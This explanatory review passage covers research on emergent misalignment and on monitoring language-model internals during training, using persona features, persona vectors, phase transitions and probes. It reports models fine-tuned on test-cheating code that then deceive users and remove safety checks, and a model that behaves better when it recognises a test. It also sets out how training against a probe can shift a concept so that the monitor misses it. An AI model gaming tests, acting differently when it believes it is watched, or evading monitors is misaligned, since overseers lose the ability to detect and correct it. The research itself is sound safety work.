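Wang and colleagues looked for the internal cause of emergent misalignment with fewer assumptions. They fitted a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to activations from the original, pretrained version of GPT-4o. They then compared each feature's activity before and after harmful fine-tuning, using 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment. They took 1,000 of the features whose activity had increased most and tested each by adding its direction to the activations of the model from before this fine-tuning.

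Ten features stood out because adding them made the normal model misaligned and subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona feature, is active on speech by morally questionable characters, including in war memoirs and in prompts that ask a chatbot to play an offensive role. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues explain that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that imitating a villain helps it predict bad advice. On this account, making the villain more active lowers the loss on the narrow training data but also makes the model behave like the villain in other ways.

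During fine-tuning, a feature that used to be active on villains' speech becomes active on the assistant's own answers, so the model groups those answers with villains' speech. Fine-tuning changed how the model used a distinction it already had.

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples each, varying the proportion of bad ones. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active for both code and health advice, but the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero at 25% bad examples for health advice and at 75% for code.

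They suggest that monitoring features could reveal undesirable behaviour earlier than ordinary tests. The feature is useful to a developer checking a dataset, because it responds to 5% contamination, which the behavioural test misses. But the comparison does not show that the internal change comes before the misbehaviour, because no model in it first showed the signal and later misbehaved. Each point on the curve is a separate model at the end of its training, and the one trained on 5% bad data had not become misaligned by then.

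Comparing final models trained on different amounts of bad data can't show whether the internal change precedes the misbehaviour. Suppose the feature's activity ends at 0.1 in the model trained on 5% bad data and at 0.5 in the one trained on 25%, and that a model misbehaves when the activity exceeds 0.4. In the 25% run, the activity might climb steadily over 100 steps, passing 0.1 at step 20 and 0.4 at step 80, which would leave 60 steps for a warning. Or it might jump from 0 to 0.5 between two checkpoints, which would leave none. The final model would be the same in both cases, so only measurements at successive checkpoints of a single run could tell the cases apart.

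The comparison at 5% is also between a continuous measure and a score that counts only answers above a threshold for malice. A graded score might also have risen at 5%.

In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programs that cheat, for example by altering the tests they are supposed to pass. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest programs. Other tests showed that it had become more likely to deceive users and remove safety checks. A researcher who saw the feature's activity rise would have had a reason to run those tests. The experiment again compared finished models, so the deception may have appeared as early as the rise in the feature's activity.

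Answers can also get worse without much activity in the toxic persona feature. This happened when GPT-4o was fine-tuned on some human-written data, much of it harmless, and gave answers that were partly incoherent and sometimes counted as misaligned. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect, but a monitor that tracked only this feature would have missed it.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a chatbot out of its restrictions), sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for refusal and the assistant's identity. Adding a single feature to a 27-billion-weight version of Gemma made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning.

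However, most of the 200 largest feature increases in each comparison had no obvious connection to alignment. Even among the roughly 30 candidates per model that Vetter and colleagues chose for their meaning, only a fifth could cause misalignment, and the size of a feature's increase did not predict its effect. A monitor that ranked features by how much they had changed would therefore mostly list harmless ones.

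### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that represents a chosen trait, and finding it doesn't require a sparse autoencoder. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it starts from a plain-language description of the trait, such as "evil". An automated procedure uses the description to generate responses with and without the trait, and the vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations. Researchers can add a multiple of the vector to strengthen the trait or subtract one to weaken it. They can also track activations along the vector to see whether training is shifting the model's character.

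For comparison, Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt the "evil" vector with Chen and colleagues' published prompts and measured drift along it at each checkpoint. This monitor missed only 8 dangerous checkpoints but flagged 64 of the 251 safe ones. Fitting the monitor differently reduced the false alarms to 21 but raised the misses to 32. Activations therefore move towards "evil" as the misalignment rate rises, but they also move that way in some checkpoints that the behavioural test rates as safe. Some of the 64 alarms may have been early warnings of misbehaviour, but Nghiem and colleagues checked this only for the seven-direction monitor.

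Research on persona vectors and persona features describes misalignment as a move towards a bad character. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful fine-tuning also blurs the differences between characters. They asked models to answer a questionnaire about moral values as each of 100 different people. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest possible rating in 19% of its answers. This rose to 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code.

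They also recorded the activations of Qwen3, a 235-billion-weight model, for 1,000 personas and counted how many directions these activations effectively varied along:

effective directions = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one direction. If four directions have equal variance, the count is 4. If one has a variance of 7 and the other three have 1 each, the count is 100/52, or about 1.9. The count was lower in the model trained on insecure code than in the original model or the one trained on secure code, most clearly in the last layers. The model trained on insecure code seems to represent different people more similarly than the original did.

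This is a change in the grouping itself, and a researcher could compute the count at every checkpoint without examples of misaligned answers. Costa and Vicente compared only models from before and after fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether the blurring starts before the misbehaviour. Harmless fine-tuning also reduced the consistency of the answers, but by a smaller amount, so such a monitor would need a harmless run for comparison.

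### A disputed phase transition

If the internal change were sudden and always came just before the misbehaviour, a monitor would only need to detect the jump. Turner and colleagues reported something close to this in 2025. They studied emergent misalignment in a very small setting, where fine-tuning could change a model only through a rank-1 adapter. This is the simplest form of LoRA, in which the whole correction to a weight matrix is the product of two lists of numbers. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), Turner and colleagues found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour, together with a sudden turn in the direction of the learned lists.

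To measure such a turn at step t, one compares the list v with its values five steps earlier and later:

turn at step t = cosine of the angle between (v at t − 5) − (v at t) and (v at t + 5) − (v at t)

If training moves v in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and their cosine is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives 1. For example, if v goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), the differences are (−1, 0) and (0, 1), and the cosine is 0. The measure uses weights from five steps later, so a monitor would report every turn at least five steps late.

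Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5, using risky financial advice. They trained the model in three phases, on bad advice, good advice and bad advice again, and also tried the opposite order, starting with good advice. They tested the model every 25 steps with eight questions, each asked 50 times.

The model became misaligned, as expected. The adapter made a sharp turn at about step 200 of the first phase, but this did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers, and no comparable turn appeared in the later phases. The measure used to detect turns rose and fell throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The size of the gradient, another proposed signal, had a single spike that Rao and colleagues regard as spurious. They found no reproducible internal transition that predicts when misalignment begins.

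Their experiment also shows how easily a difference in answer length can mislead such studies. At first, the misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of good advice, and further bad advice then had little effect, which looked like a lasting internal change. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again. A monitor fitted to the original data might have learned to detect long answers.

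This is good evidence that the reported transition is not a dependable signal, but it doesn't show that Turner and colleagues were wrong about their own runs. Rao and colleagues studied one model and mostly one dataset. They compared the timing of the turn in the rank-1 adapter with the misalignment curve from a run with a larger adapter, where misalignment could have changed at a different step. They also tracked weights rather than activations, and the adapter weights could turn sharply without much effect on how the model represents its inputs. Even a reproducible transition would give no advance warning if it happened at the same time as the change in behaviour.

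### Snapshots from a developer's own training

All these experiments use data that researchers deliberately made harmful, but developers can make similar comparisons during post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares the finished model with an earlier snapshot from the same training. Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find the features whose activity had changed most on tests of misbehaviour. Many of these tests are honeypots, invented situations in which the model could do something wrong for its own benefit, such as deleting evidence.

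The features that grew most on such tests include ones for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text and writing about AI safety. Anthropic treats all four as related to recognising a test. The features that weakened include one for mystical and often harmful AI characters and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Wang and colleagues saw roughly the opposite when they trained a model on bad advice.

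The model's output changed in the same direction. The finished model mentioned being tested in over 80% of its answers to a set of honeypots, more often than the earlier snapshot did. It is impossible to tell from two snapshots whether the features or the remarks increased first, because either could have increased at any point between them.

The card has better evidence on whether the model uses the distinction. On 100 honeypot prompts, the finished model never misbehaved. Anthropic then subtracted directions related to recognising tests from its activations. Subtracting any of these directions made the model mention being tested less often, and subtracting some of them made it misbehave, in up to 8–9% of cases. Subtracting ten random features led to no misbehaviour. The effect varied between tests, from a few percent when the model had a chance to sabotage research to zero in scenarios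 about financial crime.

In one case, the unmodified model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. After Anthropic subtracted the difference between "undergoing testing" and "having a conversation", the model deleted them. This suggests the model can use the distinction without expressing it, so a monitor that reads only the output could miss this. But the intervention may also have damaged the model's reasoning, since the model deleted the files without discussing whether to, which is unusual even for misbehaving models.

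Nearly all the same interventions stopped the earlier snapshot from mentioning tests, and its misbehaviour rose more than the finished model's. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests explains part of the improvement in behaviour over training, and that the model also improved in ways that don't depend on it. Without intervention, the features' activity in the earlier snapshot predicted which answers would be misaligned only slightly better than chance, even when the model had not mentioned a test, so it would be a weak basis for flagging any single answer.

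Anthropic also used a way of exaggerating what training had changed that needs no access to activations. The method replaces each next-token score with

exaggerated score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

If training raised a token's score from 1 to 2, setting α to 1 adds that increase again, giving 3. When the old scores came from Claude Sonnet 4, the exaggerated model mentioned being tested more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and often earlier in its answer. In one example, only the exaggerated model said the situation was designed to put pressure on it. Applying this method to successive snapshots could reveal a trend in behaviour before ordinary sampling does. Internal monitors would have to outperform this behavioural test, as well as the similar one that used exaggerated prompts to bring out hidden abilities in image generators.

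Recognition of tests has continued to increase in later models. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations seem largely to distinguish tests from real use. The company has so far found only modest effects on behaviour. These findings concern the finished model, so they do not show when in training the distinction appeared.

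## What a warning during training would need

The hope behind monitoring is that a developer could find a dangerous concept inside a model during training and act before the model misbehaves. For this to work, five things have to be true:

1. The concept forms as a grouping that a researcher can identify.
2. It forms before the behaviour that depends on it.
3. Someone can recognise it without having seen the behaviour.
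4. The developer measures the model often enough to catch it in time.
5. The alarm leads to an action that helps.

### Why some researchers want to study training itself

In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) made an early proposal to detect phase transitions during training, identify which weights change in each one, and use this to tell evaluators when and where to look. Ideally, developers could then keep misaligned values from forming, or stop the run. In a comment on the post, John Wentworth made a stronger case for focusing on sudden changes. He argued that anyone watching a model's behaviour can see where a slow change is heading, but has nothing to extrapolate from when the change is sudden.

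Hoogland and colleagues also listed four ways their plan could fail. Phase transitions might be too infrequent, so that most important structure forms gradually. They might be so frequent that nobody can tell which ones matter, or so large that each involves most of the network. Or they might be too isolated from one another to explain the finished model. The first two problems matter more for a warning than the last, since a warning only has to pick out one dangerous structure. Researchers using crosscoders have found many features that grow gradually, and even very small language models go through many sudden changes that are of no concern.

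Another commenter asked whether researchers could see a transition coming. Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the post, replied that training and test performance lag behind transitions, but he did not know whether the post's measures would respond early enough to detect a structure as it starts to form.

Biderman and colleagues make a broader case. Developers usually deal with bad behaviour after training, by fine-tuning the model or filtering its outputs, and these fixes are brittle. Fine-tuning on harmless data can undo safety training, and rephrasing a question in the past tense can get around it. They propose to judge our understanding of training by three abilities, each harder than the one before:

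- **Predicting**: forecasting a property of a model before its training ends, and ideally before it begins.
- **Intervening**: recognising that a run is going wrong and redirecting it.
- **Designing**: choosing the properties first and constructing a training procedure that reliably produces them.

An early warning needs the first of these and is useful only with some of the second. They give research on memorisation as an example of good practice. Before running any experiments, researchers hypothesised that models are more likely to memorise text that appears late in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later work with better methods confirmed the hypothesis.

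The main objection is that developers need safeguards now and can't wait for a theory. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term fixes are often necessary and want the theory to supplement them. They also warn that someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs without understanding what causes the property. A warning system based on such a curve may stop working when the developer changes the training recipe.

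### Finding the concept before the behaviour

Researchers can often identify a concept if they can label examples of it. For example, probes can separate true statements from false ones and, to some extent, distinguish tests from ordinary use. Finding new concepts without labels is less reliable, partly because of the correspondence problem. Barez and colleagues describe crosscoders that wrongly classify a feature as new after fine-tuning, when its direction may only have rotated. A monitor that raised an alarm for every feature classified as new would therefore often flag old ones.

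Whether the concept forms before the behaviour depends on the case. The internal change clearly came first when small networks learned modular addition and when a language model learned to recall facts. It came at about the same time as the behaviour when an agent learned to plan in Sokoban, and in the trait-space monitor's fine-tuning runs. So we can't assume that a new concept will form before the behaviour without testing it.

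Recognising the concept without having seen the behaviour is harder still. Progress measures come from studying a finished mechanism, and Nghiem and colleagues had to fit their monitor to examples of misaligned models. A signal found in one model also may not work in another. Nghiem and colleagues identified the three traits that worked best in each of their four models, and no trait appeared in all four sets.

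The signal can also appear without the behaviour. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports that spectral entropy fell sharply in both a small transformer and a network without attention, but only the transformer grokked.

### Testing a warning on new runs

Barez and colleagues caution that nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective. Researchers already know that a behaviour appeared and when it did. They study its mechanism after training, derive a measure from it, and apply that measure to saved checkpoints.

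It is easy to find a signal that seems to give a warning on a finished run. Suppose a researcher tries 20 worthless signals, and each independently has a 10% chance of changing shortly before the behaviour does. The chance that at least one looks like a warning is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. On a new run, that signal would again have only a 10% chance of changing shortly before the behaviour does.

Thresholds cause a similar problem. In *Feature Lottery?* (2026), researchers gradually disturbed the training of an image network, and an internal signal changed about eight epochs before the effect became visible. But they set the threshold afterwards and ran each condition only once, and they say others should not quote the result as a detection time until there are more runs.

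A prospective test avoids this by fixing everything in advance:

1. Write down the measure, the threshold for an alarm, and what counts as the behaviour.
2. Train new models, including some that can't develop the behaviour.
3. Record when the alarm goes off, without changing the rule.
4. Count the misses and false alarms, and report them along with the lead times.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, ran such a test on induction. The warning signal was the score of the previous-token head, which an induction head builds on. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, typically 975 steps after the score reached 0.10. The training loss was equally good at predicting the order in which the runs would learn induction, but it gave only 50 steps of notice.

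Howe then fixed the rule that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and trained new models under changed conditions. Some of these models could not develop induction because their training text contained no repetition.

| New runs | Ability appeared in the predicted window | False alarms where it could not develop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wider model, less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
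| Different invented language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

These are small samples. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* calculates that its ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%.

Howe also tried to make the rule fail, using a language in which the previous token is useful in itself. The head now formed whether or not the model could learn induction, and the rule gave a false alarm in all 10 runs where it could not. A stricter rule used the model's behaviour as well as its internals, by also requiring early signs of copying in its predictions. This rule raised no false alarms in those runs and gave a median lead of 1,900 steps.

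The fixed delay of 975 steps also failed as a rule, because halving the learning rate made the delay 2.3 times as long. Howe found that a ratio worked better, with the ability appearing at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. For example, an alarm at step 5,000 predicts the ability at about step 5,950. The ratio passed a further test on five new runs.

This is good evidence that a real forecast is possible, though only for small models and for one ability whose precursor other researchers had already found. The same project shows why such tests are necessary. In experiments on grokking, one signal that needed no labels had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but Howe rejected it because it raised false alarms on new runs. Howe also found that the forecasting method tuned to raise the fewest false alarms gave no advance warning when the training method changed.

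### How often to measure

A signal that appears just after one measurement goes unnoticed until the next, and people then need time to respond. In the worst case,

usable warning = lead time − steps between measurements − steps needed to respond

In Park and colleagues' image generators, the hidden ability appeared about 2,000 steps before ordinary prompts revealed it. Measuring every 1,000 steps and taking 500 steps to respond would leave at least 500 steps to spare. In fine-tuning, if the lead were 10 steps, measuring every 10 steps might leave no time to respond.

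Taking frequent measurements only around when the signal is expected would save work, but the timing can vary greatly. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports a signal that appeared at step 1,000 with one random seed and at step 13,500 with another, at the same learning rate.

Unlike researchers who study public checkpoints, developers can run a probe on the model as it trains, without saving a copy of the weights each time. This makes frequent measurement practical for a probe that needs only a hundred or so prompts, but less so for a crosscoder, which developers have to refit as training goes on.

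### False alarms when danger is rare

In Nghiem and colleagues' test, nearly half the checkpoints were dangerous, and 213 of the 218 alarms were correct. Dangerous checkpoints would presumably be much rarer in ordinary training.

Suppose 1 checkpoint in 200 is dangerous and the monitor keeps the same error rates, missing 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and flagging 2% of safe ones. Among 10,000 checkpoints, 50 are dangerous and 9,950 safe.

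| | Alarm | No alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous | 49 | 1 |
| Safe | 199 | 9,751 |

Only 49 of the 248 alarms, about one in five, are correct. In general, if b is the share of dangerous checkpoints, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate,

share of alarms that are correct = b(1 − m) / (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f)

To make half the alarms correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.5%.

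Whether one in five is good enough depends on how the developer responds to an alarm. If an alarm only triggers further tests, the monitor is very useful, because the developer tests 248 checkpoints instead of 10,000 and misses one dangerous checkpoint. If an alarm stops an expensive training run, four out of five stops are unnecessary. The harm from a miss matters too. Barez and colleagues describe work on forecasting which private text a model will memorise. There, a false alarm wastes a cheap trial run, but a miss means training a full model that leaks the text, so it makes sense to accept many false alarms.

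Lowering an alarm's threshold usually gives earlier warning but causes more false alarms. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) therefore reports every lead time with the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

The 2% false-alarm rate is uncertain because the 468 checkpoints in the test came from only 36 training runs, and errors within a run are correlated. Neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model, so if the monitor is wrong about one, it is likely to be wrong about the next. To allow for this, Nghiem and colleagues resampled whole runs, which gave a plausible range of 0.4% to 4.4%, or 40 to 438 false alarms in the example.

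Correlation matters even more for misses. Suppose a run has five dangerous checkpoints and the monitor has a 1.8% chance of missing each one. It would miss all five about twice in a billion runs if its errors were independent, but in 1.8% of runs if they always occurred together. In the second case, checking later checkpoints would add nothing.

The monitor raised no false alarms in the 12 runs that stayed safe throughout, but 12 runs are too few to show that its false alarm rate is below 2%. Even if one safe run in five set off an alarm, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing no alarms in 12 safe runs. A developer whose runs are nearly all safe would need to test the monitor on many more safe runs.

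### Having a concept is not having a goal

Even a correctly detected grouping may be harmless. A model needs the concept of deception to understand a character who lies in a novel, or to recognise a fraud and refuse to help with it. Nearly every capable language model should therefore develop a grouping for deception during pretraining, and an alarm that went off when this grouping formed would go off for all of them. Howe's rule failed for a similar reason when the previous-token head had another use.

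A model can also represent a concept without using it. In an example from *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it. Patching in the gender component from another applicant's representation would show whether the decision depends on gender, provided that the patch changes nothing else.

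Evidence of a goal would have to concern how the model chooses its actions. Suppose a model working as an agent can either report that it failed a task or hide the failure, and hiding it raises the score in some tasks but makes no difference in others. If the model tends to hide failures only when this raises its score, it may be using the concept of deception to choose. To check, a researcher could remove or swap the component that represents this concept, then see whether the choice changes and whether an equally large random change has the same effect. The case for a goal would be stronger if the result held in unfamiliar tasks, and if the model found another way to hide the failure when the usual one was blocked. A model with only a single habit, such as using a stock phrase to claim success, would not find another way.

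Barez and colleagues caution that changing an activation can affect several features at once, so a changed choice is evidence of causal influence but not a full explanation. The direction might also work in one kind of task and fail in another.

Repeating the test at successive checkpoints would show when the model began to use the concept. This could still give a warning, because the intervention might have a measurable effect before the bad action becomes common. For example, strengthening the concept might raise the probability of hiding a failure from 0.1% to 1%. A researcher could detect that increase by comparing the model's probabilities directly, whereas a hundred ordinary trials would have only about a one in ten chance of revealing an action with a probability of 0.1%. No experiment discussed so far has followed a goal-relevant concept from its formation to its use in choosing actions.

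### From an alarm to an action

Barez and colleagues describe how a developer could act on a warning. The developer decides in advance which quantity to monitor, what range is acceptable, and how to respond if the model leaves that range. The response might be to change the training data, or to return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with different settings. After intervening, the developer tests whether the problem is gone and stays gone. No published system carries out the whole process at scale.

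Some of the individual steps work. In one study that Barez and colleagues cite, researchers filtered text related to biological hazards out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights, and the models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. But the researchers made that decision before training, so they did not need a warning.

To find out whether an intervention helps, a developer could continue training several copies of the model from the same checkpoint, some with the intervention and some without. The timing of the intervention may matter a lot. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which copies trained from an early checkpoint with different randomness could end in quite different solutions, while copies trained from a later checkpoint ended in closely related ones. If dangerous concepts behave similarly, a developer warned late in training might still have time to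 act but need a much larger change to affect the outcome.

### Training on the monitored signal

The most direct response to an alarm is to train the model until the alarm stops, but that training can break the monitor without removing the concept.

Suppose a layer's activation has two numbers, the first of which encodes an unwanted concept, and the network's answer depends on their sum. A developer blocks the first number, so the answer no longer depends on the concept. If the concept helped with the task, the network now makes more errors, which are correlated with the concept. Gradient descent reduces these errors by making the second number larger whenever the concept is present. The old probe reads only the first number, so it doesn't detect this change, but a new probe fitted to the current activations detects the concept again.

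*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* proves a version of this for a two-layer linear network. The concept starts to reappear immediately, at a rate that depends on how useful it is for the task, and along a direction the rest of the network already uses.

The same thing happened in language models. The researchers trained Mistral, a 7-billion-weight model, to give fewer harmful answers by penalising the harmfulness that a probe detected in its activations. Over 400 updates, the original probe's score for telling harmful answers from safe ones fell from 0.87 to 0.30, where 0.5 is chance, so it now usually rated harmful answers as less harmful than safe ones. Newly fitted linear probes still scored 0.83–0.87, so the concept had moved rather than disappeared.

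How the signal enters training matters a lot. When the probe's score was used only as a reward, training could make harmful answers less likely but could not directly adjust the activations to improve that score. Over 50 updates, the original probe's score stayed at 0.84 or above, compared with about 0.6 when training acted through the probe.

Refitting a linear probe is not always enough to find a concept the network still uses. In a small network, the researchers removed the concept's current direction again every few steps. Linear probes then found almost nothing, but a nonlinear probe recovered the concept almost perfectly, and the network kept using it. In other experiments, on image classifiers, some penalties seemed to erase the concept from the layer. So when a probe finds nothing, the concept may be gone or may have moved. The paper suggests trying the original probe first, then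 a refitted linear probe, a nonlinear probe, a probe on another layer, and finally a separate model that reads the inputs or outputs. It leaves open whether its mostly favourable results hold for the largest models.

A developer can weaken a monitor even without training on it. Suppose a training recipe always produces a dangerous model, and the monitor misses 5% of such models. A developer who keeps retraining until the monitor raises no alarm will end up with a dangerous model that passes, after 20 attempts on average. One precaution is to use a second monitor, with its own labelled prompts, only to check the result and not for any decisions about training.
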